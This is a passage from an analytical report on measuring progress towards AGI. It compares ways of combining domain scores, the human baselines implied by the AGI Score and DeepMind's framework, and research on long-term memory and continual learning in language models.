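But more than half of the gap comes from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude scored 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6%, its harmonic mean would have been 14%. When a difference of 0.6 percentage points on one benchmark outweighs every other difference between two models, the harmonic mean is mostly measuring noise in scores near zero.

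A low score can also mean different things on different tests. In a domain of the AGI Score, it is supposed to mean that the system falls short of an educated adult, but on MathArena Apex it means that the problems are extremely difficult, and most educated adults would get none of them right. Treating the MathArena Apex score as the weakest link confuses a hard test with a weak ability. Fourati accepts that any such total has to be interpreted in light of its benchmarks, but the problem is worse for a non-compensatory rule than for a plain average, because the hardest test can dominate the result.

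### The agreement with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati offers results from two other benchmarks as evidence for the area measure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's area score of 24% than to its plain average of 58%. Likewise, a result of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, is much closer to GPT-4's area score of 7% than to its plain average of 27%.

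The two near-matches did not last, and two would be weak evidence even if they had. The second test in the same paper already matched poorly, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% on the area measure but 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

Results from 2026 suggest that the agreement was a coincidence of timing. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). No one has published an AGI Score for it, but that score would have to be about 90% or more for the area measure to match the ARC-AGI-2 result, because the area measure can never exceed the plain average. If Opus 5 still scored zero on storage, its area measure could not exceed 38%, even if it scored 100% on everything else.

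*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning program in that year's contest scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning, this score doesn't show that the program could follow a conversation, recognise a tune or remember what happened last week. A good ARC-AGI-2 result could not track balance across ten domains for long.

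Because this check failed, the benchmarks give no independent support for Fourati's measure, and the case for it depends on the argument about weak links. The failure does not prove that the plain average is better.

### Intelligence as a cluster of abilities

One could also keep an ordinary average and separately test whether the abilities keep working together when conditions change. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together, though the boundaries are fuzzy and individuals vary. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is likewise a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them working together, so testing only the abilities would miss part of it.

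The first of the proposal's two parts is a new set of weights. Reynolds would base them mostly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor *g* in people, and partly on judgments about which abilities the others rely on. An illustrative set gives reasoning 14%, working memory 12% and speed 6%.

Oddly, the weighting gives storage only 7%, although one of Reynolds's main complaints about equal weights is that they penalize a total lack of memory too little. By the cap formula, a system with no storage could then reach 93%, compared with 90% under equal weights. GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds also claims that 95% on speed would not compensate for 40% on storage, but under these weights swapping the two scores would change the total by only about half a point.

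Reynolds presents the weights as a provisional starting point, so the particular numbers matter less than their source, which is correlations among people. Those correlations describe how abilities vary together within the human range, and GPT-5 is outside that range. They can't show what happens to a mind with no memory storage at all, because nearly everyone in the sample has some.

The second part, a set of tests for persistence, does more to address the problem. Reynolds proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1:

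- **Profile stability.** The evaluator repeats the whole battery after a delay, with reworded questions, or with tools removed, and checks whether the same domains are still strong and weak. The index is based on correlation, so a system that became uniformly half as good would still get full marks. Reynolds therefore reports the change in level separately.
- **Durable learning.** The evaluator teaches the system something new, tests it at once, and tests it again one, three and seven days later in fresh sessions without tools. The index is the average share retained.
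- **Error correction.** The system gets about five attempts at a hard task with a little feedback. It earns credit for reducing its errors overall and loses some for attempts that make things worse.

Reynolds combines the three scores with a geometric mean. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.54, where a plain average would give 0.67. A system that retained nothing would therefore score very low, whatever its total on the ten domains. Reynolds uses the same floor constant as Fourati, so the same problem arises. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the combined index is about 0.01, but a floor of 0.01 would raise it to 0.20.

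Reynolds gives no measurements of real systems but makes testable predictions, which most proposals of this kind do not. For example, Reynolds predicts that among models with equal reasoning scores, those with poor durable learning will lose much more of their reasoning ability after 72 hours.

This prediction looks doubtful for the usual kind of language model. If a company does not change the model between Monday and Thursday, a new session starts from the same state on both days, so there is no reason to expect the model to reason worse about new problems on Thursday. It would lose only what it picked up on Monday. By Reynolds's own criterion, a model that kept its reasoning scores without durable learning would be evidence against the account.

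Reynolds also makes a more promising prediction. If two systems have nearly equal totals but clearly different stability, Reynolds predicts that the more stable one will do better on long tasks and give more consistent results in ordinary use within six months. That result would be good evidence that the total alone leaves out something important.

### Whether tools can make up for a missing ability

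Defenders of compensation can point out that people who need an AI system to remember things already give it a very long document to read at the start of each session, or let it search a database, instead of waiting for it to develop long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that search can retrieve facts but cannot replace a memory of experience.

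These are fair objections to calling a workaround a memory, but weaker objections to counting the results it produces. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning between steps and summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

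François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts settings of this kind as long as they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for the benchmark. The standard setup in which ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra also lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Workarounds that people build for one task transfer less well to other tasks. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 software hand-made for one game in the same benchmark, and it scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on one it had not seen before, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the software.

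Reynolds suggests distinguishing useful support from a crutch by testing the system with all its tools, then with damaged tools, then with none. If the score falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, the tools were extending an ability the system already had, but if it falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, they were substituting for one it lacked. As a rough guide, Reynolds allows a loss of less than 20 points at each step and treats a loss of more than 30 as a sign of a crutch.

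GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly fails by that guide, because removing its retained reasoning and summaries lowered its score by 30.5 points. This seems harsh, since a person who forgot all her reasoning after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and that wouldn't show that she had been relying on a trick.

Burnell and colleagues would avoid the problem by testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get. They admit it is awkward that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

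### The argument from the weakest link

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also supports the weakest-link argument. The model's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell by four-fifths when it lost its reasoning between steps, so poor memory can lower performance in other domains. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, in which one defective part limits the power of the whole however good the other parts are.

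If poor memory makes a system worse at reasoning, its reasoning score is already lower, and a plain average reflects that. A non-compensatory rule would add a further penalty and so count the same weakness twice. This objection holds only if the tests are long enough for memory to matter. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite scoring zero in memory storage, because it could finish those tests in one session. Neither score would reflect the harm poor memory would do to a project lasting several weeks.

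Fourati also cites the correlations among human abilities and evidence that limits on working memory and speed hold back reasoning. These findings are evidence that abilities are connected in people, but they give little support to a particular formula. Standard IQ tests add up subtest scores to get an overall score, even though the people they measure have these same connected abilities.

A simple model reconciles much of what the two sides believe. Suppose that 40% of the tasks people care about require memory of earlier days. A system with no storage fails all of those, even if it is excellent at mathematics, but can still do the other 60%. Its weakest required ability determines whether it succeeds at a given task, but its successes add up across tasks. This matches the cap formula with w = 0.4 and s = 0, which gives a cap of 60%. If every task needed memory, w would be 1 and the system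 would score zero, as it does under the lowest-score rule.

Under this model, a domain's weight should be the share of tasks that need it, minus any share that tools can cover. Burnell and colleagues make a roughly equally strong claim when they write that a system with a serious weakness in one faculty would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, though "some" could mean 5% or 50%.

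Reynolds describes an experiment that would help settle how much one weak domain should lower the total. Researchers would weaken one ability on purpose and measure how far performance falls elsewhere. Without such results, a weight of 10% and Fourati's range for p are both guesses.

How much a strong domain should compensate for a weak one also depends on how the total will be used. Reynolds thinks a weighted sum may be acceptable for describing a system, but not when the intended use has a requirement that nothing else can offset. For example, a system's skill at arithmetic doesn't make an invented citation acceptable to a law firm.

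Calling a system AGI implies a requirement like this. A system that retains nothing from one day to the next lacks the versatility of a well-educated adult, whether its total is 57% or 90%. Aguilera Briones likewise reads the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring parity across the whole profile. When used to judge whether a system is AGI, a plain average is harmless at 100% but can be badly misleading at scores just below that.

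### The same end point by different paths

Under every rule considered here, a total of 100% requires 100% in every domain. No domain can score above 100%, so nothing can offset a domain that falls short, and any average that gives every domain some weight will be below 100%. The same is true of the lowest score, and of Fourati's area measure, which averages numbers that are all at most 100%. The total could reach 100% despite a shortfall only under a rule that ignored that domain or took the best score instead of combining them.

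The table shows how the path changes. It starts from GPT-5's published scores and compares two ways of improving them, with no floor in the geometric mean.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as graded | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Storage full, nothing else changed | 67% | 61% | 30% |
| Everything else full, storage still at zero | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

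A company that wanted a higher arithmetic mean would do best to leave storage alone if the other domains were easier to improve, since it could gain 33 points from them. The same work would not raise the geometric mean until storage improved. The arithmetic mean could rise steadily for years and then stop at 90%, while the geometric mean could show no progress and then jump suddenly. Neither would reliably show how quickly the system was becoming more useful.

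The means also converge as the gaps between domain scores close. With nine domains at 100% and the last at 90%, the arithmetic mean is 99.0%, the geometric mean is 98.95% and the harmonic mean is 98.9%. The choice of mean matters a great deal when a system scores 0% in a domain, but hardly at all when it falls slightly short in one.

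## Whether a person would score 100%

Under every rule considered so far for combining domain scores, 100% requires full marks in every domain, so what that score means in human terms depends on the pass marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they test abilities well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. But full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not a typical graduate. Most educated adults might have any given ability on the test, but very few have all of them.

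### What full marks require

| Part | What earns full marks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Science, social science and history | The top grade of 5 on Advanced Placement exams in two subjects from each group | 6 |
| Algebra | Over 90% on the algebra problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 2 |
| Induction | The 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, in pictures and in words | 4 |
| Recall of a set | 90% precision and 90% recall on a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours | 1 |
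| Fluency and speed | At least the level of a typical well-educated adult on 16 separate tests | 16 |

The Advanced Placement row means a 5, the top grade, in at least six subjects, each hard to get even for candidates who have studied the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a 5 as sufficient for the point, so a lenient grader could accept other evidence, but they don't name a lower grade that would also earn it.

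Full marks in algebra require competition-level skill. One sample problem asks for ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are integers satisfying ab + c = 100, bc + a = 87 and ca + b = 60. The answer is 276, with a = −9, b = −12 and c = −8. Many graduates would not solve it. Full marks in calculus also require some multivariable calculus.

For the word list, recall is the share of the list that a person names, and precision is the share of the named words that were on it. With 20 words, a person would have to name at least 18 and add no more than two wrong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify how long the person may study the list. Few people could pass the test two days after hearing the words once, but many could if they had an hour to rehearse.

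Each of the 16 fluency and speed tests has a pass mark at about the average for well-educated adults, the group that defines the standard. Roughly half of those adults would fail any given test, so they would lose about 8 of the 16 points on average. Even if they got everything else right, their average score would be only about 92%.

One point requires generating short, natural-looking videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no one can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to express a complicated mental image. They include visual generation as a proxy for imagination rather than as a direct counterpart of a human skill.

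Other parts should be easier for people than for current AI systems. Most adults can remember the plot of a film for two days. They can also pass the hallucination test without knowing the answers to its obscure questions, since "I don't know" is not a false answer.

### The odds of passing everything

Suppose a battery has 50 items and 95% of educated adults would pass each one. If the results were independent, about 8% of those adults (0.95⁵⁰) would pass all 50, and the other 92% would fail at least one, even though every item is easy.

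However, human abilities are positively correlated, so the same people tend to fail several tests, and more people pass every test than if abilities were unrelated. The table gives the share of people who would pass every test under a simple model. The model treats each test result as the sum of a part common to all the tests and a part specific to that test, with both parts following a bell curve.

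| Correlation between any two tests | 50 tests that 95% of people pass | 16 tests that 50% of people pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.0015% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 6% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% |

If the correlation between tests is 0.5, the chance of being above the median on all n tests is exactly 1/(n + 1), or 1/17 for 16 tests. At that correlation, the common part of a score varies as much as each specific part. A person whose common part is −1, for example, is above the median on every test only if all 16 specific parts exceed 1. In general, the common part with its sign reversed must be the smallest of 17 numbers drawn from the same bell curve, and each of the 17 is equally likely to be the smallest.

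Real correlations differ from pair to pair. Jolakoski and colleagues assume, without measuring it, a correlation of 0.65 between acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. A higher correlation helps much more when the tests are easy than when the pass mark is at the median.

Raven's matrices lower the odds further, since only a tenth of any population scores at or above its own 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify which population they use. If it is the general public, and educated adults average one standard deviation higher, about 39% of them would reach the public's 90th percentile. Adding the six top grades, the competition algebra and the word list probably brings the share who would score 100% to well below 1%. The model is crude, but 100% would be a common human score only if the correlations were very high.

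Nobody appears to have given the whole battery to people, so it is unclear whether a typical graduate would score 90% or 60%. Testing people would involve at least six exams, films of up to three hours, and memory tests two days or a week after the first session. Somebody would also have to fix the questions first.

### Google DeepMind's human comparison

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticize existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the AGI Score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose making human results part of the measurement. Their framework has ten faculties, the last two of which combine several of the others.

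| Faculty | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Telling one speaker from another |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Controlling a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions but noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone do it |
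| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some facts |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards goals | Planning, or suppressing a habit |
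| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular subjects | Devising a new scientific hypothesis |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding well | Negotiating |

Evaluators would first test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should audit them. They should also vary in format and difficulty, because a format's quirks can raise or lower both human and machine scores.

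A large sample of people would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample could include anyone who has finished secondary school, so it would be broader than the AGI Score's "well-educated" adults and probably easier to outperform.

Finally, the evaluators would score each person and each system in every faculty, and report the percentage of people each system beats. They could combine the task results or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while accounting for each question's difficulty. Burnell and colleagues also want a margin of uncertainty on each estimate, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

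Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample in each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. They note that beating the best person in every faculty would be a somewhat stronger requirement, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

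Few people would fit the two higher profiles. In the simple model with correlations of 0.5, about 9% of people are above the median in all ten faculties, and about one in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. The top profile therefore describes a system that can rival a different specialist in each faculty, which is much closer to many people's combined abilities than to any one person's.

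The choice of threshold also matters in the middle of the range. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI systems, sets the top of each scale at the level of a "median" well-educated adult, but defines that level as the 50th to 75th percentile. In the same model, raising the threshold from the 50th to the 75th percentile cuts the share of people who reach it in all ten abilities from 9% to about 1.5%. The paper sensibly recommends that evaluators publish the human results and show how the total score changes with the threshold.

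Along with the framework, Burnell and colleagues announced a public Google contest to design tests for five of the abilities. They see large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Neither contest results nor human baselines collected under the new protocol appear to be public, so the framework cannot yet show where any system falls in the human range.

### Above the median in all ten, or 100% on average

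A system that is above the human median in all ten faculties differs from one that averages 100% of the human level. In these invented results, the median person scores 100, and scores can go higher.

| System | Results | Average | Above the median in all ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 in every faculty | 105 | Yes |
| B | 150 in five faculties, 50 in the other five | 100 | No |
| C | 120 in nine faculties, 0 in the tenth | 108 | No |

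System C has the highest average even though it completely lacks one ability. This can't happen with an AGI Score of 100%, because no domain can earn more than 10 points to make up for another. However, a score of 100% still does not mean "above the median in everything".

A system at the 55th percentile of well-educated adults in every ability would be above the median in each and would pass all 16 fluency and speed tests. But it would lose 2 of the 4 points for Raven's matrices. It could also lose 6 points for the Advanced Placement subjects and 4 for the advanced halves of algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so its AGI Score could be 88% or lower.

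A system could also score 100% and be below the median in a faculty on Google DeepMind's list. The AGI Score has no separate domain for attention, metacognition or social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues say it covers social ability in several places, including tests of theory of mind and of recognising emotions in faces, but a system could pass these and still negotiate poorly.

### Whether human tests work on machines

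Both frameworks borrow from research on people, and psychologists disagree about some of that research. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they refer readers to two 2019 articles on its strengths and limitations. These are John Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC* and Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom's *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, which covers empirical, clinical and policy problems.

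Critics of tests based on the theory often say that general ability explains most of the reliable differences between people's scores, which leaves little for the broad abilities to explain separately. A psychologist who reads much into one person's separate scores may therefore be interpreting noise. This is a serious problem for diagnosing a child, but a smaller one for AI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, and that difference is clear without careful statistical analysis.

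That uneven profile is a reason to doubt that AI abilities are related as human ones are. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 language models, but it may reflect differences in how much computation was used to train them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this work and a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues as showing that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with training computation. More computation tends to improve everything at once, much as age does in children. If a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate, mostly because older children are better at all three. The correlation would be little evidence of how the abilities depend on one another in a single child.

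The general factor may also be weaker in newer models, according to Krakauer's preliminary figures. There is real evidence for a general factor in AI, but it does not show that this factor is the same as general ability in people, or that the CHC domains are the natural divisions beneath it.

A test that measures an ability well in people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists call a test invariant across two groups if equally able members of both groups have the same chance of each result. Hendrycks and colleagues do not check whether their benchmark is invariant across people and machines, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

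An educated adult who gets a 5 in chemistry has probably learned to solve new problems in the subject, while a model may have seen very similar questions in training. Repeating a short list of words tests the limits of a person's attention but is trivial for a model that has the list in its input. Burnell and colleagues point out that people read by sight or touch, whereas language models receive text directly, which has no close human equivalent. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

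A system's memory score can depend on whether the benchmark separates short-term from long-term memory, as psychologists do for people. Burnell and colleagues regard the two as mechanisms of the human brain that may not apply to AI, so they would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the distinction and test long-term storage in a new session. A system that carried everything in one very long session might do well under the first approach and get zero under the second.

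The October 2025 post *a bad definition of agi*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that a real AGI could fail a test built around human minds. It borrows an example from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which wolf-like animals are intelligent only in packs of four or five. A machine that worked this way would fail if graders switched off some of its parts as "external tools". The post also questions why the rules count a search engine as a workaround but let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, even though this uses skill with language to make up for weak logic.

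The objection is right that a low score does not prove a lack of general intelligence. A blind professor, for example, could lose all 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for Raven's matrices in pictures, and so score at most 84%, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. A score of 100% might therefore be good evidence of AGI without being a requirement for it. The objection applies less to GPT-5's zero for storage, because the model could retain almost nothing between sessions by any built-in means that the graders allowed.

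Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the criticism that they assume AI minds work like human ones. They say their equal weights express "agnosticism about the relative importance of different cognitive abilities in AI systems". They also use Raven's matrices only to measure abstract inductive reasoning, not as a strong sign of a system's overall intelligence.

This is a good reason not to copy the weights from human data. Reynolds prefers weights based partly on human correlations, but would still have AI companies publish the equal-weight score as well and show how much the choice of weights changes the result. Equal weights don't fix a badly chosen list, though. If a test measures memorisation instead of reasoning, weighting it the same as the others doesn't correct that, and an ability missing from the list has a weight of zero.

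## Long-term memory, the domain scored at zero

GPT-5's zero in long-term memory storage caps its total at 90%. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now keep notes between sessions. Whether they should still score zero depends on how well the notes work and whether a grader counts them.

### What the ten points require

Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points to associative memory (linking previously unrelated things), 3 to meaningful memory (remembering the gist of events and stories) and 3 to verbatim memory (reproducing material exactly).

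| Type | Test | Example | Delay | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Linking across senses | Name the person whose voice or face this is | 48 hours | 2 |
| Associative | Personal preferences | Sign off emails the way the user asked, without a reminder | A week | 1 |
| Associative | Procedures | Encrypt a message in a named cipher | 48 hours | 1 |
| Meaningful | Stories | Explain the plot of a new 3,000-word story | 48 hours | 1 |
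| Meaningful | Films | Explain why a character acted as she did | 48 hours | 1 |
| Meaningful | Episodes | Say which of two topics came up first | About a week | 1 |
| Verbatim | Short sequences | Repeat a phone number, limerick or short proof | 48 hours | 1 |
| Verbatim | Sets | List 10 to 20 words in any order | 48 hours | 1 |
| Verbatim | Designs | Redraw a circuit diagram | 48 hours | 1 |

The grader has to open a new session for each test so that the system can't look back at the original material. The grader also has to disable external tools such as internet search.

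The delays are measured in hours' or days' "worth of experiences", and the experiences matter more than the hours, because files don't degrade over a few days and neither do a model's weights when nobody is training it. New material can impair recall, either because notes pile up until the right one is hard to find or because training on later facts damages the memory of earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how much material two days should contain. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 48 hours without a break would read 720,000 words, but a grader could defend a much smaller amount, which would make the test easier.

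Suppose the grader in the cipher test invents a "Harbour cipher", which reverses a word, then moves the first letter forward one place in the alphabet, the second two places, and so on. MOON becomes NOOM and then OQRQ. After two days' worth of other work, the grader opens a new session and asks for MOON in the Harbour cipher without repeating the rule. The system fails if it misapplies the rule, even if it can recite it.

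### Why nothing carries over

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context, which is the contents of the current session. During the lesson, the context includes the cipher's rule. In the new session, the context contains only the request, and the lesson didn't change the weights, so apart from random variation, the model will answer as if the lesson had never happened.

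The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this in a formula. A learner has weights θ and saved state s, meaning anything it keeps outside the weights, and an experience e updates them:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Anything that lasts from one session to the next has to change θ or s. An ordinary chat changes neither.

### Four ways to remember a cipher

The simplest remedy is never to end the session, so the rule stays in the context where the model can look back at it. But long sessions take a lot of computation. In standard attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text to the others, doubling the text means about four times as many comparisons. Keeping the session open also can't earn the points, because the test requires a new session.

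Saved notes change s. During the lesson the system writes the rule to a file, and in the new session the surrounding software finds the file and puts it in the context. The model then follows the rule as if someone had just explained it. This fails if the system never wrote the rule down, wrote it down wrongly, or can't find it. But a person can inspect and repair the notes. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, favours external memory partly because an operator can correct or delete an item without retraining the model.

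A small add-on to the weights, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA), changes θ but leaves the original numbers alone. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million entries, the trainer adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together these have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an adapter that keeps adjusting to experience as one possible form of real long-term memory. The cipher's rule would then be stored in the model itself, so the model wouldn't have to look it up.

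The last option is to keep training the main weights while people use the model. According to Khoja and Hiscott, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in August 2025 that a model's weights could change even during a conversation. One obstacle is that nobody has tested the changed model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of certification is the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, more than the computing time, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights.

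### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on a new fact can erase facts it learned earlier. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes ax + by, and should learn that the input (1, 1) gives 1 and that (1, 0) gives 0. Starting from zero, training on the first fact raises both weights to 0.5. Training on the second then lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 0.5, since b has no effect when y is 0. The network now gets the second fact right but outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for the first.

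It could have fit both facts, because a = 0 and b = 1 satisfies them exactly, and training that alternated between the two would approach that solution. Mixing old examples into new training is called rehearsal. It works well, but the trainer has to keep the old examples or generate substitutes.

Researchers described the problem in 1989, and scaling models up has not solved it. *CLaaS* (2026), which updates models from feedback during use and relies on rehearsal, cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

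O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the damage with invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts below −10 °C. They trained twenty facts, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. For each fact they trained a new adapter and merged it into the model before starting the next. They then asked the model questions that the training had not included, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

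After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if training had repeated each fact in two fixed forms, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples of each fact. The original model scored 91%, under more lenient marking, when given the relevant fact in its prompt, so putting the fact in the prompt still worked far better than training.

In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact, then on ten others, and varied the training method for each stage separately. How the model had learned the first fact made little difference. Retention of that fact was 8% or 9% when the ten later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% or 48% when they came as varied examples. Careless later training could therefore erase something a company had taught a model carefully. Forcing the adapters to change the model in more separate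 directions hardly improved retention.

The forgotten facts left traces. When the model failed every question about a fact after repetitive training, it typically still retained about 69% of the original boost to the statement's likelihood. Researchers may be able to build on these traces, but a test that grades only answers gives no credit for them.

Google's proposed solution stores new knowledge in separate weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes a model that alternates between use and an offline phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components while in use. Offline, it activates unused low-rank modules, trains them to reproduce what the short-term components held, and then clears those components for reuse.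 It also generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them, and trains on the ones it keeps. The underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), calls the first offline stage "knowledge seeding" and the second "dreaming".

The most encouraging result for memory in the weights is that the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in sequence and hardly got worse at the earlier ones, which it lost under ordinary fine-tuning. But learning to translate draws on thousands of related examples, while the storage tests show the system a face or a limerick only once. The framework also beat ordinary fine-tuning at absorbing facts from passages. That is closer to what the storage tests require, but it doesn't test whether the system can recall a conversation two days later.

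*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, without ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The model improved a skill, which the storage tests barely cover, and the experiment did not involve remembering what a user had said.

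Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In late October, Google Research still described deployed models as "largely static". No leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from its users' sessions.

### How well saved notes work

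The memory available to users is mostly notes. Anthropic defines "agent memory" as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, excluding changes to the weights, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

Deciding what to write is the hard part because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) observes, Claude has to judge what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. Anthropic gave two models a folder for notes and had them play the video game Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps. According to the Hungarian site Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), the older model, Sonnet 3.7, filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge. It once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 wrote ten files with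 about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded strategies and lessons, and left out what it could read off the screen.

Fable 5 is a much stronger model overall, so the badges alone don't show that better notes made the difference. A second experiment is more informative because the notes were the same at the start. Claude had recorded a building as being on the wrong side of a mountain, so it believed it had already crossed. With the faulty note, it fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then had the model check the same folder against the full log of the session. Anthropic also calls this process dreaming, although here it edits files and doesn't change the weights. The model found and corrected the error, then reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is only one case, but it clearly shows how a model can keep acting on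 a false note until the note is checked against a record.

Anthropic also tried this on a large scale, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports in *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*. Over 128 idle periods, Claude turned 350,000 internal documents from the software company Stainless into a cross-referenced wiki, and accuracy on 25 hard questions rose from 13% to 48%. That test was small, and even the improved system missed about half the questions. On documents about company mergers, a knowledge base built the same way was 87% accurate, compared with 73% for ordinary search.

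The best controlled comparison is Apple's *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models through MetaClaw, a benchmark of 346 rounds of assistant work spread over 30 simulated workdays. The agent stops and restarts between sessions, and a simulated clock skips the idle time. Claude Code's built-in memory raised every model's accuracy by 6 to 20 points, with an average gain of about 13. Opus 4.8, for example, went from 48.6% to 60.4%.

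Separate memory products had mixed results. Hindsight raised Opus 4.8's score to 74.0%. But in another agent program, Hermes, adding Mem0 lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's accuracy to 63.3%, from 71.4% with the built-in memory. Jung and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the model, its software and its memory together. They also found that training a small model to use memory better raised its MetaClaw score by up to 11.8 points.

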